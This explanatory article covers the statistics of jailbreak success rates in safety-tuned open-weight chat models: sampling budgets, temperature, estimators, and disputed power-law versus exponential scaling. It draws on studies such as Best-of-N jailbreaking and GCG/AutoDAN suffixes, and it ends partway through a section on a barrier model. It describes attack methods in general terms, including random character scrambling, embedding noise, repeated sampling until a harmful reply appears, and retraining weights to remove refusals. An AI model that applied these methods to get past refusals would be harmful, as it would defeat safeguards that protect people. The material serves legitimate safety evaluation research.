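# How jailbreak success rates rise with repeated sampling and temperature in safety-tuned open-weight chat models

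## What is measured, on which models and with which settings

A jailbreak is any prompt or procedure that gets a chat model to fulfil a harmful request its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers usually score both jailbreaks and the models they target by attack success rate (ASR), the share of a list of harmful requests on which the model ends up complying. A chat model draws its reply partly at random, so it may refuse a request on one try and comply on the next. ASR therefore usually rises when each request is tried a hundred times instead of once. It also depends on the temperature, a setting that makes the draws more or less random. Most published curves of success against number of tries come from fairly small models, of about 1 to 13 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025.

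### Open-weight chat models and safety tuning

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The families that recur in jailbreak studies are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Developers also release much larger models than these studies use. Z.AI, a Chinese company that co-wrote the framework, counts a trillion-parameter model among its open releases.

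Developers usually put a chat model through safety tuning before release. In its simplest form, this means further training on examples that pair unsafe prompts with refusals or safe answers (*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, 2026). Too much of this training can make the model refuse harmless requests as well. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) therefore names two rates to optimise: how often the model violates a safety policy and how often it wrongly refuses.

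*Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. This cut the model's rate of unsafe replies on a broader set of tests from 0.26 to 0.0014, but raised its refusal rate on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts worded to look unsafe, from 0.02 to 0.74. The tuned model still occasionally produced unsafe replies, which a test with one reply per request could easily miss.

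### Why a refusal is only probable

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $q$ as the product of these steps:

$$P(y \mid q) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

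Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written before it. Some possible replies to a request are refusals and some are harmful. The request's per-attempt success probability, $p$, is the total probability of the harmful replies. Safety tuning lowers $p$, often greatly, but does not necessarily bring it to zero.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models respond differently to the same harmful request. Four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered every one of 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, replies to 18 to 28% of the requests received more than one label. One request for harmful instructions received three refusals, nine partial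 answers and eight full ones.

Some of that variation comes from the middle label, for partial answers. On average, 24.9% of requests changed label under the three-way scheme, compared with 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals. Stability also varied by topic. For 89% of the copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies got the same label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests was that unstable. So $p$ differs greatly between requests, which an average over a list doesn't show.

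### One attempt, step by step

Every test starts from a prompt set, a fixed list of harmful requests. HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text form. AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), includes 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. Larsen's 876 requests come from these two lists, with duplicates removed.

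An attempt is one pass through the whole test for one request:

1. The tester takes a request from the prompt set.
2. The tester may reword it, which here means changing its form at random while leaving the meaning recognisable. Papers call this an augmentation. Many tests skip the step and send the request as it stands.
3. Software wraps the request in the model's chat template, the fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The template may also carry a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation.
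4. The model writes a reply, token by token, until it finishes or reaches a length limit.
5. A judge reads the reply and marks it harmful (1) or not (0).

Some settings in these steps are easy to overlook. The official Qwen2.5 template, as reproduced in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), includes a system line that gives the model's name and maker and instructs it to be helpful, so a tester who writes no system prompt may still be using one. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length limit could shift the success rate by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges of earlier work, and they fixed it at 512 tokens.

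The judge can be a person, a rule that searches for set phrases, or a classifier, which is now often a language model. Mazeika and colleagues tested judges on replies that open with a refusal but then comply, on random harmless paragraphs, and on harmful text about a different request. Many of the judges then in use did badly. A reply that doesn't refuse isn't always harmful, so *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports separate labels for refusal and harm. Some judges return a score instead of a verdict. Beyer and colleagues use a score from 0 to 1 and count a success when the score passes a threshold.

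### Temperature, greedy decoding, top-k and top-p

Decoding is the procedure that picks the tokens in step 4. At each position the model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a raw score $z_i$, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature. A sampling decoder draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and recalculates the probabilities from the longer text. One unlikely token near the start can therefore change the rest of the reply.

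Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a vocabulary of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Only the temperature changes between the columns:

| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Token 2 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Token 3 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Token 4 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A higher temperature shifts probability from the most likely token to less likely ones without changing their ranking. Raising T from 0.5 to 2 increases the least likely token's chance of being drawn from about one in a thousand to about one in thirteen. If the most likely token begins a refusal, the refusal becomes less certain. Harmful replies do not necessarily become more likely, because some of the probability shifts to tokens that lead to nonsense.

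Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token and uses no random numbers. Sampling at temperature T approaches greedy decoding as T approaches 0. Setting T to 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software that accepts this value generally switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding.

In principle, a greedy decoder gives the same reply to an unchanged prompt every time, so a hundred attempts reveal no more than one. In practice, Larsen found that five greedy replies to the same request were all identical for 73.4% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% on Qwen 2.5 7B. The replies probably differ because rounding on graphics processors varies slightly between runs.

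Two further settings exclude improbable tokens from sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (a different p from the success probability above). Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* after finding that unrestricted sampling from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produced text that became incoherent. They attributed this to the tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together receive too much probability.

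In the four-token example at T = 1, top-k with k = 2 keeps the first two tokens, with probabilities 0.76 and 0.24. Top-p with a threshold of 0.9 keeps three tokens at T = 1 but only two at T = 0.5, so the temperature also affects how many tokens top-p keeps.

A top-k or top-p cut gives each discarded token probability zero at that position, so drawing more replies cannot produce it there. No reply is strictly impossible without a cut, because every token keeps some probability, though many replies are too improbable ever to be drawn. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), practitioners almost always combine temperature with top-k or top-p, so a stated temperature describes only part of the procedure. Larsen switched both cuts off, while *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* used T = 0.6 with a top-p threshold of 0.95.

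### From attempts to a success rate

Let the prompt set contain $K$ requests, and let $s_{i,j}$ be the judge's mark, 0 or 1, for attempt $j$ on request $i$. The sample budget $N$ is the number of attempts allowed for each request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, define two rates, which in this notation are:

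$$\text{ASR@1} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_{i,1}\right] \qquad \text{ASR@}N = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \max(s_{i,1},\dots,s_{i,N})\right]$$

ASR@1, the one-shot rate, is the expected share of requests that succeed on a single attempt. ASR@N is the expected share with at least one success in N attempts, and the failure rate at N is 1 − ASR@N. ASR@N is the same whether the tester draws all N replies at once or stops at the first success. Feng and colleagues treat each attempt as a fresh draw of the rewording, the reply and, if the judge is random, the verdict.

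If a judge counts 0, 0, 1 and 4 successes on four requests with five attempts each, five of the 20 attempts succeeded, so the estimated ASR@1 is 25%. Two of the four requests had at least one success, so the estimated ASR@5 is 50%. Authors have published both kinds of figure under the bare name "attack success rate".

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object to the name "attack success rate" because it suggests a share of attacks. The figure is usually the share of goals that an attacker reached, which rises when the attacker gets more tries at each goal. The paper calls ASR@N "Top 1 of K", where K is the number of tries, but other papers use "Top-1" for different quantities, so the formula identifies the measure more reliably than the label does.

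### What the person running the model controls

A company that serves a closed model through its own interface can check who its customers are, monitor their use and enforce its policies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that this control generally ends once the weights are public, because nobody can centrally monitor the copies and users can trivially disable any content filter shipped with the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the developer also cannot take a release back.

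Anyone who runs the weights locally chooses the template, system prompt, temperature, top-k, top-p, length limit and number of replies. No provider caps their queries or closes their account after repeated refusals. They can also retrain the weights to remove the refusals, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary. The remaining limit is computing resources. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open models take substantial hardware and expertise to serve. This limit is less restrictive for small models, and Larsen's single-author study collected 70,080 replies.

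This freedom also makes open-weight models convenient to study, since a researcher can keep the weights fixed and vary one setting at a time. The resulting rates usually describe the model alone, so they are not directly comparable with rates from tests of a commercial service, which measure the model together with any filters around it.

Many early attack studies judged a single greedy reply per prompt. Mazeika and colleagues did the same in HarmBench, citing efficiency. Beyer and colleagues describe a later shift towards testing many candidates that each have a lower chance of success. One of their examples is Best-of-N, a method Hughes and colleagues published in late 2024, which tries up to 10,000 reworded versions of a request. Huang and colleagues had already drawn 392 replies per request in 2023.

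A single greedy reply measures only ASR@1 at temperature 0, and gives little information about the replies a user would get at other settings or with more tries. The open question is how ASR@N changes with the number of tries N and the temperature T when the model, prompt set and judge stay the same.

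## From the odds on one prompt to a curve for a whole prompt set

Take a single request with per-attempt success probability $p$. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of any other, all $N$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. In every other case at least one succeeds, so for this request

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-(1-p)^N$$

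Solving for $N$ gives the number of attempts needed for a chosen chance of success $q$:

$$N = \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Per-attempt success probability p | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 |

For small $p$, these are roughly $0.7/p$ and $3/p$. So if a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, someone who tries about 700 times will more likely than not get at least one harmful reply.

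Each further attempt multiplies the request's failure rate by the same factor, $1-p$, so the rate falls exponentially. At $p = 0.01$, it halves about every 69 attempts, to 50%, then 25%, then 12.5%. The failure rate forms a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic axis against $N$ on a linear axis.

Most published plots put $N$ on a logarithmic axis, where the success rate of a single request follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero while $N$ is far below $1/p$, climbs steeply around $1/p$, and flattens out near 100%. The climb from 5% to 95% takes about a 58-fold increase in $N$ for any small $p$, so changing $p$ only shifts the curve left or right.

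Much of the mathematics comes from research on code-writing models, which calls the same quantity pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes its tests. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) plots the S-curve for $p = 0.04$ and calls it "rather pointless" to report pass@k for a single problem, since $p$ already fixes the whole curve. Reporting pass@k becomes useful for a set of problems that differ in difficulty.

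### Averaging over unequal requests

If request $i$ has success probability $p_i$, the rate for a prompt set of $K$ requests is the average of $K$ such curves:

$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

Suppose a third of the requests have $p = 0.1$, a third 0.01 and a third 0.001. To the nearest percent (or tenth, where it matters), the success rates are:

| N | Requests with p = 0.1 | Requests with p = 0.01 | Requests with p = 0.001 | Whole set: ASR@N |
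|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

The average success rate rises much more gradually than the rate for any single prompt. It starts below 5% at one attempt and reaches 95% only at about 1,900, because each tenfold increase in $N$ mostly raises the success rate on a different third of the prompts.

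The requests still unbroken after many attempts are mostly the resistant ones. A request picked at random from this set has a 3.7% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. If it has already failed 100 times, its chance on the next attempt is only 0.36%. The chance drops because the failures are evidence that the request is one of the hard ones, not because the model has become more careful. Past a few thousand attempts, nearly all the remaining failures come from requests with $p = 0.001$, so the failure rate of the whole set falls exponentially again and is about a third of $0.999^N$. On any finite list where every $p$ is above zero, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially at a rate set by the most resistant request.

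The single-request formula has to be applied to each request before averaging. Putting ASR@1 straight into the formula would give an ASR@100 of 98% for the set above instead of 58%, because it would count repeated successes on the same request. An easy request may succeed ten times in 100 attempts, which raises the average of $p$, but it can add only one broken request to ASR@100.

For this reason ASR@1 does not fix the curve. If every request has $p = 0.05$, ASR@1 is 5% and ASR@100 is 99%. If a tenth of the requests have $p = 0.5$ and the rest have $p = 0$, ASR@1 is again 5%, but ASR@100 is 10% and no budget will raise it further. In general,

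$$\text{ASR@1} \;\le\; \text{ASR@}N \;\le\; 1-(1-\text{ASR@1})^N$$

The upper limit applies when all requests are equally hard, and the lower one when every $p$ is either 0 or 1. Greedy decoding of an unchanged prompt comes close to the lower limit, which is flat, because the replies barely vary. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each of 159 HarmBench requests 500 times at temperature 0 without rewording it, and the success rate hardly rose.

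The tasks in real sets often differ widely in difficulty. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. If $p$ had been 0.288 for every problem, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them. Three example problems in the paper had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, and the hardest would remain unsolved after 100 samples about 61% of the time.

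This unevenness can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Feng and colleagues tested two on GPT-4.1-mini, a closed OpenAI model. One appended text written by a language model trained for that purpose, and the other randomly changed letters and capitalization in the request. The trained attack had the higher ASR@1, but the random changes had overtaken it by $N = 15$. At $N = 1{,}000$ they reached 93%, against 75% for the trained attack. The random changes were therefore more dangerous at almost any realistic number of attempts, though a test with one attempt per request would have ranked them lower.

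### How exponentials add up to a power law

Hughes and colleagues averaged over HarmBench and found that, for most of the models they tested, the failure rate fell roughly as a power law, $N^{-b}$ for some fixed $b$. (They plotted $-\ln(\text{ASR@}N)$, which is close to the failure rate when the success rate is high. At 90% success, it is 0.105 and the failure rate is 0.100.) Under a power law, ten times as many attempts always divide the failure rate by the same factor, $10^b$, which is only about 2 when $b = 0.3$. An exponential falls much faster, so it is odd that an average of exponentials should follow a power law.

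Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace the power law to the most resistant requests. Let $f(p)$ be the density of success probabilities, that is, the share of requests in a narrow band around $p$ divided by the width of the band. Under mild conditions,

$$f(p) \sim C\,p^{\,b-1} \;\text{ as } p \to 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 1-\text{ASR@}N \sim C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b} \;\text{ as } N \to \infty$$

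The sign $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1, and the gamma function $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant for a given $b$. A density of this form near zero is both necessary and sufficient for a power law with exponent $b$.

The reason is that a budget of $N$ attempts sorts the requests at around $p = 1/N$. A request with $p = 10/N$ survives with a probability of about 0.005%, while one with $p = 0.1/N$ survives about 90% of the time. The failure rate is therefore close to the share of requests with $p$ below $1/N$. If the density near zero is $C\,p^{b-1}$, that share is

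$$\int_0^{1/N} C\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp = \frac{C}{b}\,N^{-b}$$

This already has the right exponent. The constant is slightly off because survival does not really switch from yes to no at $1/N$. For small $p$, $(1-p)^N$ is close to $e^{-Np}$, and using this smooth weight in place of the sharp cut gives

$$\int_0^{\infty} C\,p^{\,b-1}e^{-Np}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

The upper limit can run to infinity because the weight is negligible except near zero. For the same reason, the easy requests don't affect the exponent, however many there are.

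$b$ describes how requests are concentrated near $p = 0$. At $b = 1$, the density approaches a positive value as $p$ approaches 0. When $b$ is below 1, the density rises without limit, so there are many very resistant requests and the failure rate falls slowly. In the simplest case, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the failure rate is exactly $1/(N+1)$, which is 50% at one attempt, 10% at nine and 1% at 99.

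A more flexible case is the Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Schaeffer and colleagues and Feng and colleagues show that it leads to a power law with exponent α, while β affects only the constant. In a simulation, Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4, which give an average $p$ of 9%. The exact formula gives failure rates of 91%, 59%, 26%, 11% and 4% at $N$ = 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The last two tenfold increases in $N$ each divide the failure rate by about 2.5, as the power law predicts ($10^{0.4} \approx 2.5$), but the increase from 1 to 10 divides it by only 1.5. The power law describes large $N$, so the start of a curve can look quite different.

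Many distributions give no power law. If all requests share one value of $p$, the average is exponential, just as it is for each request. The same is true if the values of $p$ vary but stay above some positive minimum, such as when they are spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues use this to explain the one exception among the models they analysed, the open-weight Llama 3 8B. Every request succeeded on that model within the budget, so there was no tail of nearly unbreakable requests to slow the average down.

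The mild conditions rule out a density that oscillates wildly near zero and, more importantly in practice, a group of requests with $p$ exactly zero. With such a group, the failure rate levels off at the group's share of the list, as it did at 90% in the example above. No finite test can distinguish $p = 0$ from a $p$ of one in a billion, so we cannot use the theorem to determine whether a model would eventually comply with everything. A real prompt set also has only a few hundred values of $p$ rather than a true density, so a power law can hold at most over a range of budgets. Even within such a range, it is disputed whether measured curves follow a power law. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues for a log-normal spread of $p$, under which the exponent slowly changes with $N$.

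### Estimating the curve from recorded attempts

Nobody knows $p$ for a real request. A tester has a record of, say, $G$ attempts, of which $H$ succeeded. The crudest way to estimate ASR@N is to take $N$ of those attempts and look for a success among them. For a single request this gives either 0% or 100%, and Chen and colleagues warn that results obtained in this way can vary a lot from run to run. They use the whole record instead:

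$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N} = 1-\frac{\binom{G-H}{N}}{\binom{G}{N}}$$

Here $\binom{G}{N}$ is the number of ways to choose $N$ of the $G$ attempts, and $\binom{G-H}{N}$ is the number of ways to choose $N$ failures. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no success. If two of ten recorded attempts succeeded and $N = 5$, then 56 of the 252 possible selections contain only failures, and the estimate is $1 - 56/252$, or 78%. The tester computes this estimate for each request and averages over the prompt set.

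Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give a short proof that the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value. Any $N$ of the $G$ independent attempts form a valid run of $N$ attempts. The yes-or-no result of each such run is right on average, so the average over all of them is too. This average is also more precise than the result of a single run. For a request with $p = 0.01$, the true ASR@10 is 9.6%. A single run of ten attempts estimates it with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, while a record of 1,000 attempts reduces that to about 3. One record also gives the whole curve up to $N = G$, without the jumps of a single run.

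Chen and colleagues show that estimating $p$ as $H/G$ and inserting it into $1-(1-p)^N$ gives a result that is too low on average. With $p = 0.01$ and a record of 100 attempts, the true ASR@100 is 63%, but this method gives 47% on average. In 37% of such records there is no success, so the estimate is zero. Records with two or three successes give estimates that are too high, but no estimate can exceed 100%, so they don't make up the difference.

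The estimator has limits of its own. It needs at least $N$ recorded attempts, and Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimator exists with fewer. Going beyond $G$ requires an assumption about how $p$ is distributed. Chen and colleagues stayed well inside the limit, with 200 samples per problem and estimates for up to 100. More attempts also sharpen only the figures for the requests on the list, and do nothing to make the list more representative. On the practical side, the binomial coefficients soon become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, so software multiplies the fraction out one factor at a time:

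$$\frac{\binom{G-H}{N}}{\binom{G}{N}} = \prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{G-H-j}{G-j}$$

The tester also has to fix $G$ in advance. Hughes and colleagues stopped sampling a request at its first harmful reply, or after 10,000 attempts. This saves a great deal of computing and doesn't affect the success rate at the full budget, but it distorts the estimates for smaller budgets. A record that ends at the first success has $H = 1$, so the estimator reduces to $N/G$. For a request with $p = 0.01$, the average estimate of ASR@1 is then 4.7%, nearly five times the true value, because a few early successes produce very high estimates. Hughes and colleagues drew their curves by resampling from such records, which amounts to the same calculation, so those curves are probably too high at small budgets. Continuing to a fixed $G$ after a success avoids the problem.

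### When attempts are not independent

Everything above assumes that attempts on the same request are independent and share one value of $p$, which implies an exponential decline for each request. Schaeffer and colleagues tested for this decline on the 159 HarmBench requests from Hughes and colleagues' experiments and on 128 mathematics problems. They found it for every request and problem, including the HarmBench requests sent to Llama 3 8B.

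This support is weaker than it seems. The paper computes each request's curve with the estimator above, which uses only the totals $G$ and $H$ and ignores the order of the attempts. When $G$ is much larger than $N$, the result is close to $1-(1-H/G)^N$ whatever the attempts were like, so the nearly exponential shape comes partly from the estimator itself. The mathematics problems at least had 10,000 independent attempts each, but the HarmBench records stop at the first success, which is too little data to show the shape of a curve. Hughes and colleagues also collected these data in batches of 60, and "independent attempts" is "not fully correct" for them, according to an appendix to the paper that treats the matter as a minor correction. The case for exponential decline on a single request therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic, which holds only if the tester makes each attempt a fresh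 draw.

Reusing random seeds most directly breaks the assumption that attempts are independent. A sampler turns a seed into a fixed sequence of random numbers, so the same prompt with the same seed and settings gives essentially the same reply. Suppose a script cycles through ten seeds to make 100 attempts at a request with $p = 0.01$. It makes only ten distinct draws, so its chance of at least one success is about 10% instead of 63%. A cache that returns a stored reply whenever a prompt is repeated is worse, because all 100 attempts then amount to one draw. Both faults make a model look safer than it is, and both are easy to detect by counting the distinct replies.

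A subtler error is to count the wrong thing as an attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises using the estimator with the number of test cases for one program in place of the number of programs. A jailbreak test would make the same error if a judge marked one reply against ten criteria and the result was entered as ten attempts. That makes $G$ larger without adding information about what the model would write next time.

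Random rewording fits the formula as long as every attempt uses a new rewording. In that case, $p$ is the average success probability over all the rewordings the method might produce. Several replies to the same rewording are not independent attempts at this average $p$, because they all depend on how well that one rewording works. If one rewording in ten gives $p = 0.5$ and the others give 0, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 99% of the time when each uses a new rewording, but only 10% of the time when they all use the same one. These are the same numbers as for the two prompt sets with an ASR@1 of 5%, with rewordings in place of requests.

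Attacks that learn from earlier tries are a different matter, since there the dependence is the whole point. Some use a second language model to read each refusal and revise the prompt, and others improve a piece of added text step by step. Biroli excludes such iterative attacks from the independent-attempt framework. The chance of success now changes along the way, and if $p_j$ is the chance at step $j$ given that all earlier steps failed, the formula becomes

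$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{N}(1-p_j)$$

An attack that learns well has a rising $p_j$, so its failure rate can fall faster than exponentially, while $p_j$ falls for an attack that keeps repeating an ineffective approach. The subset estimator does not apply in either case because it treats all steps as interchangeable. To measure such an attack, a tester can restart it many times with fresh seeds and record the step at which each run first succeeds. The share of runs that succeed by step $N$ estimates ASR@N for the request. This method requires the runs to be independent, but not the steps within them.

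## The shape of measured curves and the dispute over their law

How a curve bends depends on how many requests have a success probability close to zero. Researchers have to measure that number, and they disagree about the results. Most of the argument starts from the Best-of-N experiments that Hughes and colleagues published in December 2024. They used 159 HarmBench requests, excluding copyright requests and those that come with supporting text. They made up to 10,000 attempts per request, each time randomly scrambling letters, changing capitals and altering characters before sampling one reply at T = 1. GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, judged the replies, and the researchers read every reply it flagged. They counted a partial answer as a success if it contained information relevant to the request.

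The jailbreak success rate ended at 94% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which the paper calls Llama 3 in one place and Llama 3.1 in another. It ended at 52% for a Llama 3 8B model defended by circuit breakers, extra training that disrupts the internal states that lead to harmful text. The defence helped considerably, but the model still complied with about 83 of the 159 requests.

For each model, Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve

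$$-\ln(\text{ASR@}N) = a\,N^{-b}$$

Taking logarithms of both sides turns this power law into a straight line with slope $-b$. The researchers resampled their records to get 100 curves per model and averaged them. They spaced the values of $N$ evenly on a logarithmic axis so that large budgets would not dominate the fit. They dropped the first five points and fitted the line by regression. The line fits well for many models. The slope $b$ is similar across them, so ten times as many attempts divides $-\ln(\text{ASR@}N)$ by about the same factor on most of them. The models differ mainly in the height $a$, which sets where each curve starts and varies a lot.

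The fit is imperfect in ways that matter for the later dispute. GPT-4o's curve bends slightly downwards, so its failure rate falls faster than the fitted line. The curves for Llama 3 and for Claude 3 Opus, a closed Anthropic model, flatten at large $N$. Sampling stopped at the first success, which probably inflated the success rates at small $N$ and so made the fitted slopes too shallow.

The same experiments suggest that the tail of resistant requests comes partly from the prompt set. For each model, Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts needed. The rankings agreed closely for most pairs of models, with rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 (1 would mean identical rankings). Correlations with the model that used circuit breakers were only 0.3 to 0.5, so this defence seems to protect against a different set of requests.

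### The Llama 3 8B exception

The failure rate of Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law, which Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to every request succeeding within the budget. This is hard to reconcile with the 94% success rate that Hughes and colleagues report, which leaves nine or ten requests unbroken, or with their remark that the curve flattens. The human regrading probably explains the difference. Sampling normally stopped once GPT-4o had flagged a reply. If a researcher later rejected that reply, the request was counted as unbroken, even though the rest of its budget was unused. Hughes and colleagues warn that the resulting plateau wrongly suggests a limit. Schaeffer and colleagues may have used the flags from before the regrading, which would count every request as broken, including those GPT-4o misjudged. The true success rate at 10,000 attempts would then lie between 94% and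 100%, and the shape of the curve's end depends on a handful of doubtful verdicts.

The reasoning behind the explanation holds either way. For one distribution in which $p$ never falls below a minimum $p_{\min}$, Schaeffer and colleagues derived a failure rate proportional to $(1-p_{\min})^N/N$ at large $N$, an exponential times a power law.

### An exponential factor under strong adversarial prompts

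A product of this kind is the central result of Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. They compared plain harmful requests with requests to which they had added adversarial text, and drew many replies to each. Two published methods supplied the text. GCG, which comes from the paper that introduced AdvBench, optimises a string of tokens against the model, and AutoDAN evolves a more readable prompt. Without added text, the failure rate fell roughly as a power law in $N$. With it, the failure rate on many models fell faster, and the curve fitted a power law with an extra exponential factor:

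$$1-\text{ASR@}N \;\sim\; C\,N^{-b}\,e^{-\mu N}$$

The extra factor is hard to see at small budgets. With $b = 0.3$ and $\mu = 0.001$, it multiplies the failure rate by 0.90 at 100 attempts, by 0.37 at 1,000, and by less than 1/20,000 at 10,000. On log-log axes, the curve looks straight until $N$ reaches a few hundred, then falls below that line.

Both forms follow from one assumption about the safest requests. Let $q = 1-p$ be the probability that a single reply to a request is safe. Across all possible requests, $q$ has an upper limit, written $e^{-\mu}$. If $\mu = 0$, some requests have $q$ arbitrarily close to 1. If $\mu > 0$, even the safest request has a jailbreak probability of $1-e^{-\mu}$ per attempt, or about $\mu$ when $\mu$ is small. Halder and colleagues assume that the share of requests with $q$ within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the limit is about $c\,\varepsilon^{b}$ for small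 $\varepsilon$.

The formula then takes two steps. A request with $q = e^{-\mu}(1-\varepsilon)$ survives $N$ attempts with probability $e^{-\mu N}(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The factor $e^{-\mu N}$ is the same for every request, so it comes out of the average. What remains is the average of $(1-\varepsilon)^N$ over a power-law density, which is the integral behind Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem, and it gives

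$$1-\text{ASR@}N \;\sim\; c\,\Gamma(b+1)\,N^{-b}\,e^{-\mu N}$$

When $\mu = 0$, this reduces to their power law. On this account, a strong adversarial prompt makes the typical request easier to jailbreak and also leaves no request almost perfectly safe.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* covers models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, a wider range than in most work on these curves. They include instruction-tuned models from the Llama family and from the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo family. The requests come from sets such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and Mistral-7B, another open-weight model, judges the responses. Not every model shows the exponential factor. Under attack, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct bends sharply, while the curve for a closed OpenAI model, which the paper calls GPT-Turbo-4.5, stays nearly straight. Halder and colleagues conclude that the form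 of the law depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety tuning.

They also built a toy theory, based on the physics of disordered magnets, to show how the assumption could arise. In this theory, a "reply" is a string of binary choices, and the likely strings form clusters, some of which count as unsafe. Adversarial text acts like a magnetic field pointing towards the unsafe clusters. Some prompts stay almost perfectly safe when the field is weak, but none do when it is strong. The theory shows that the assumption can hold in a system simple enough to solve, but it doesn't show that the assumption holds in Llama.

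### A barrier model and a drifting exponent

In a September 2026 paper, Biroli rejects the fixed power law even for weak attacks and doubts that the exponential part is a property of the model. The experiments cover five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. A base model has had only its original training on text. The two tuned Qwen models faced 400 AdvBench requests each, and the other three faced 100 each. Only the two tuned Qwen models faced 10,000 attempts per request, so the evidence for large numbers of attempts comes from one model family.

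For most of these attempts, Biroli added random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that stand for the tokens when they enter the model, and left the text of the request unchanged. This requires access to the weights. In a smaller control run with the character changes of Hughes and colleagues, the fitted numbers changed but the form of the model still held. The main judge was Granite Guardian, an IBM classifier, with HarmBench's own classifier as a check.

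In the barrier model, a harmful reply requires the text to get over a barrier, and its probability falls exponentially with the barrier's height. One part of the barrier, $\alpha$, belongs to the request. The other part changes with each random disturbance and follows an exponential distribution with a rate $\beta$ that again belongs to the request. (Temperature acts only on the changing part.) When every attempt uses a new disturbance and one reply, all that matters is the average over disturbances. At T = 1 that average is

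$$p = e^{-E}, \qquad E = \alpha + \ln\left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

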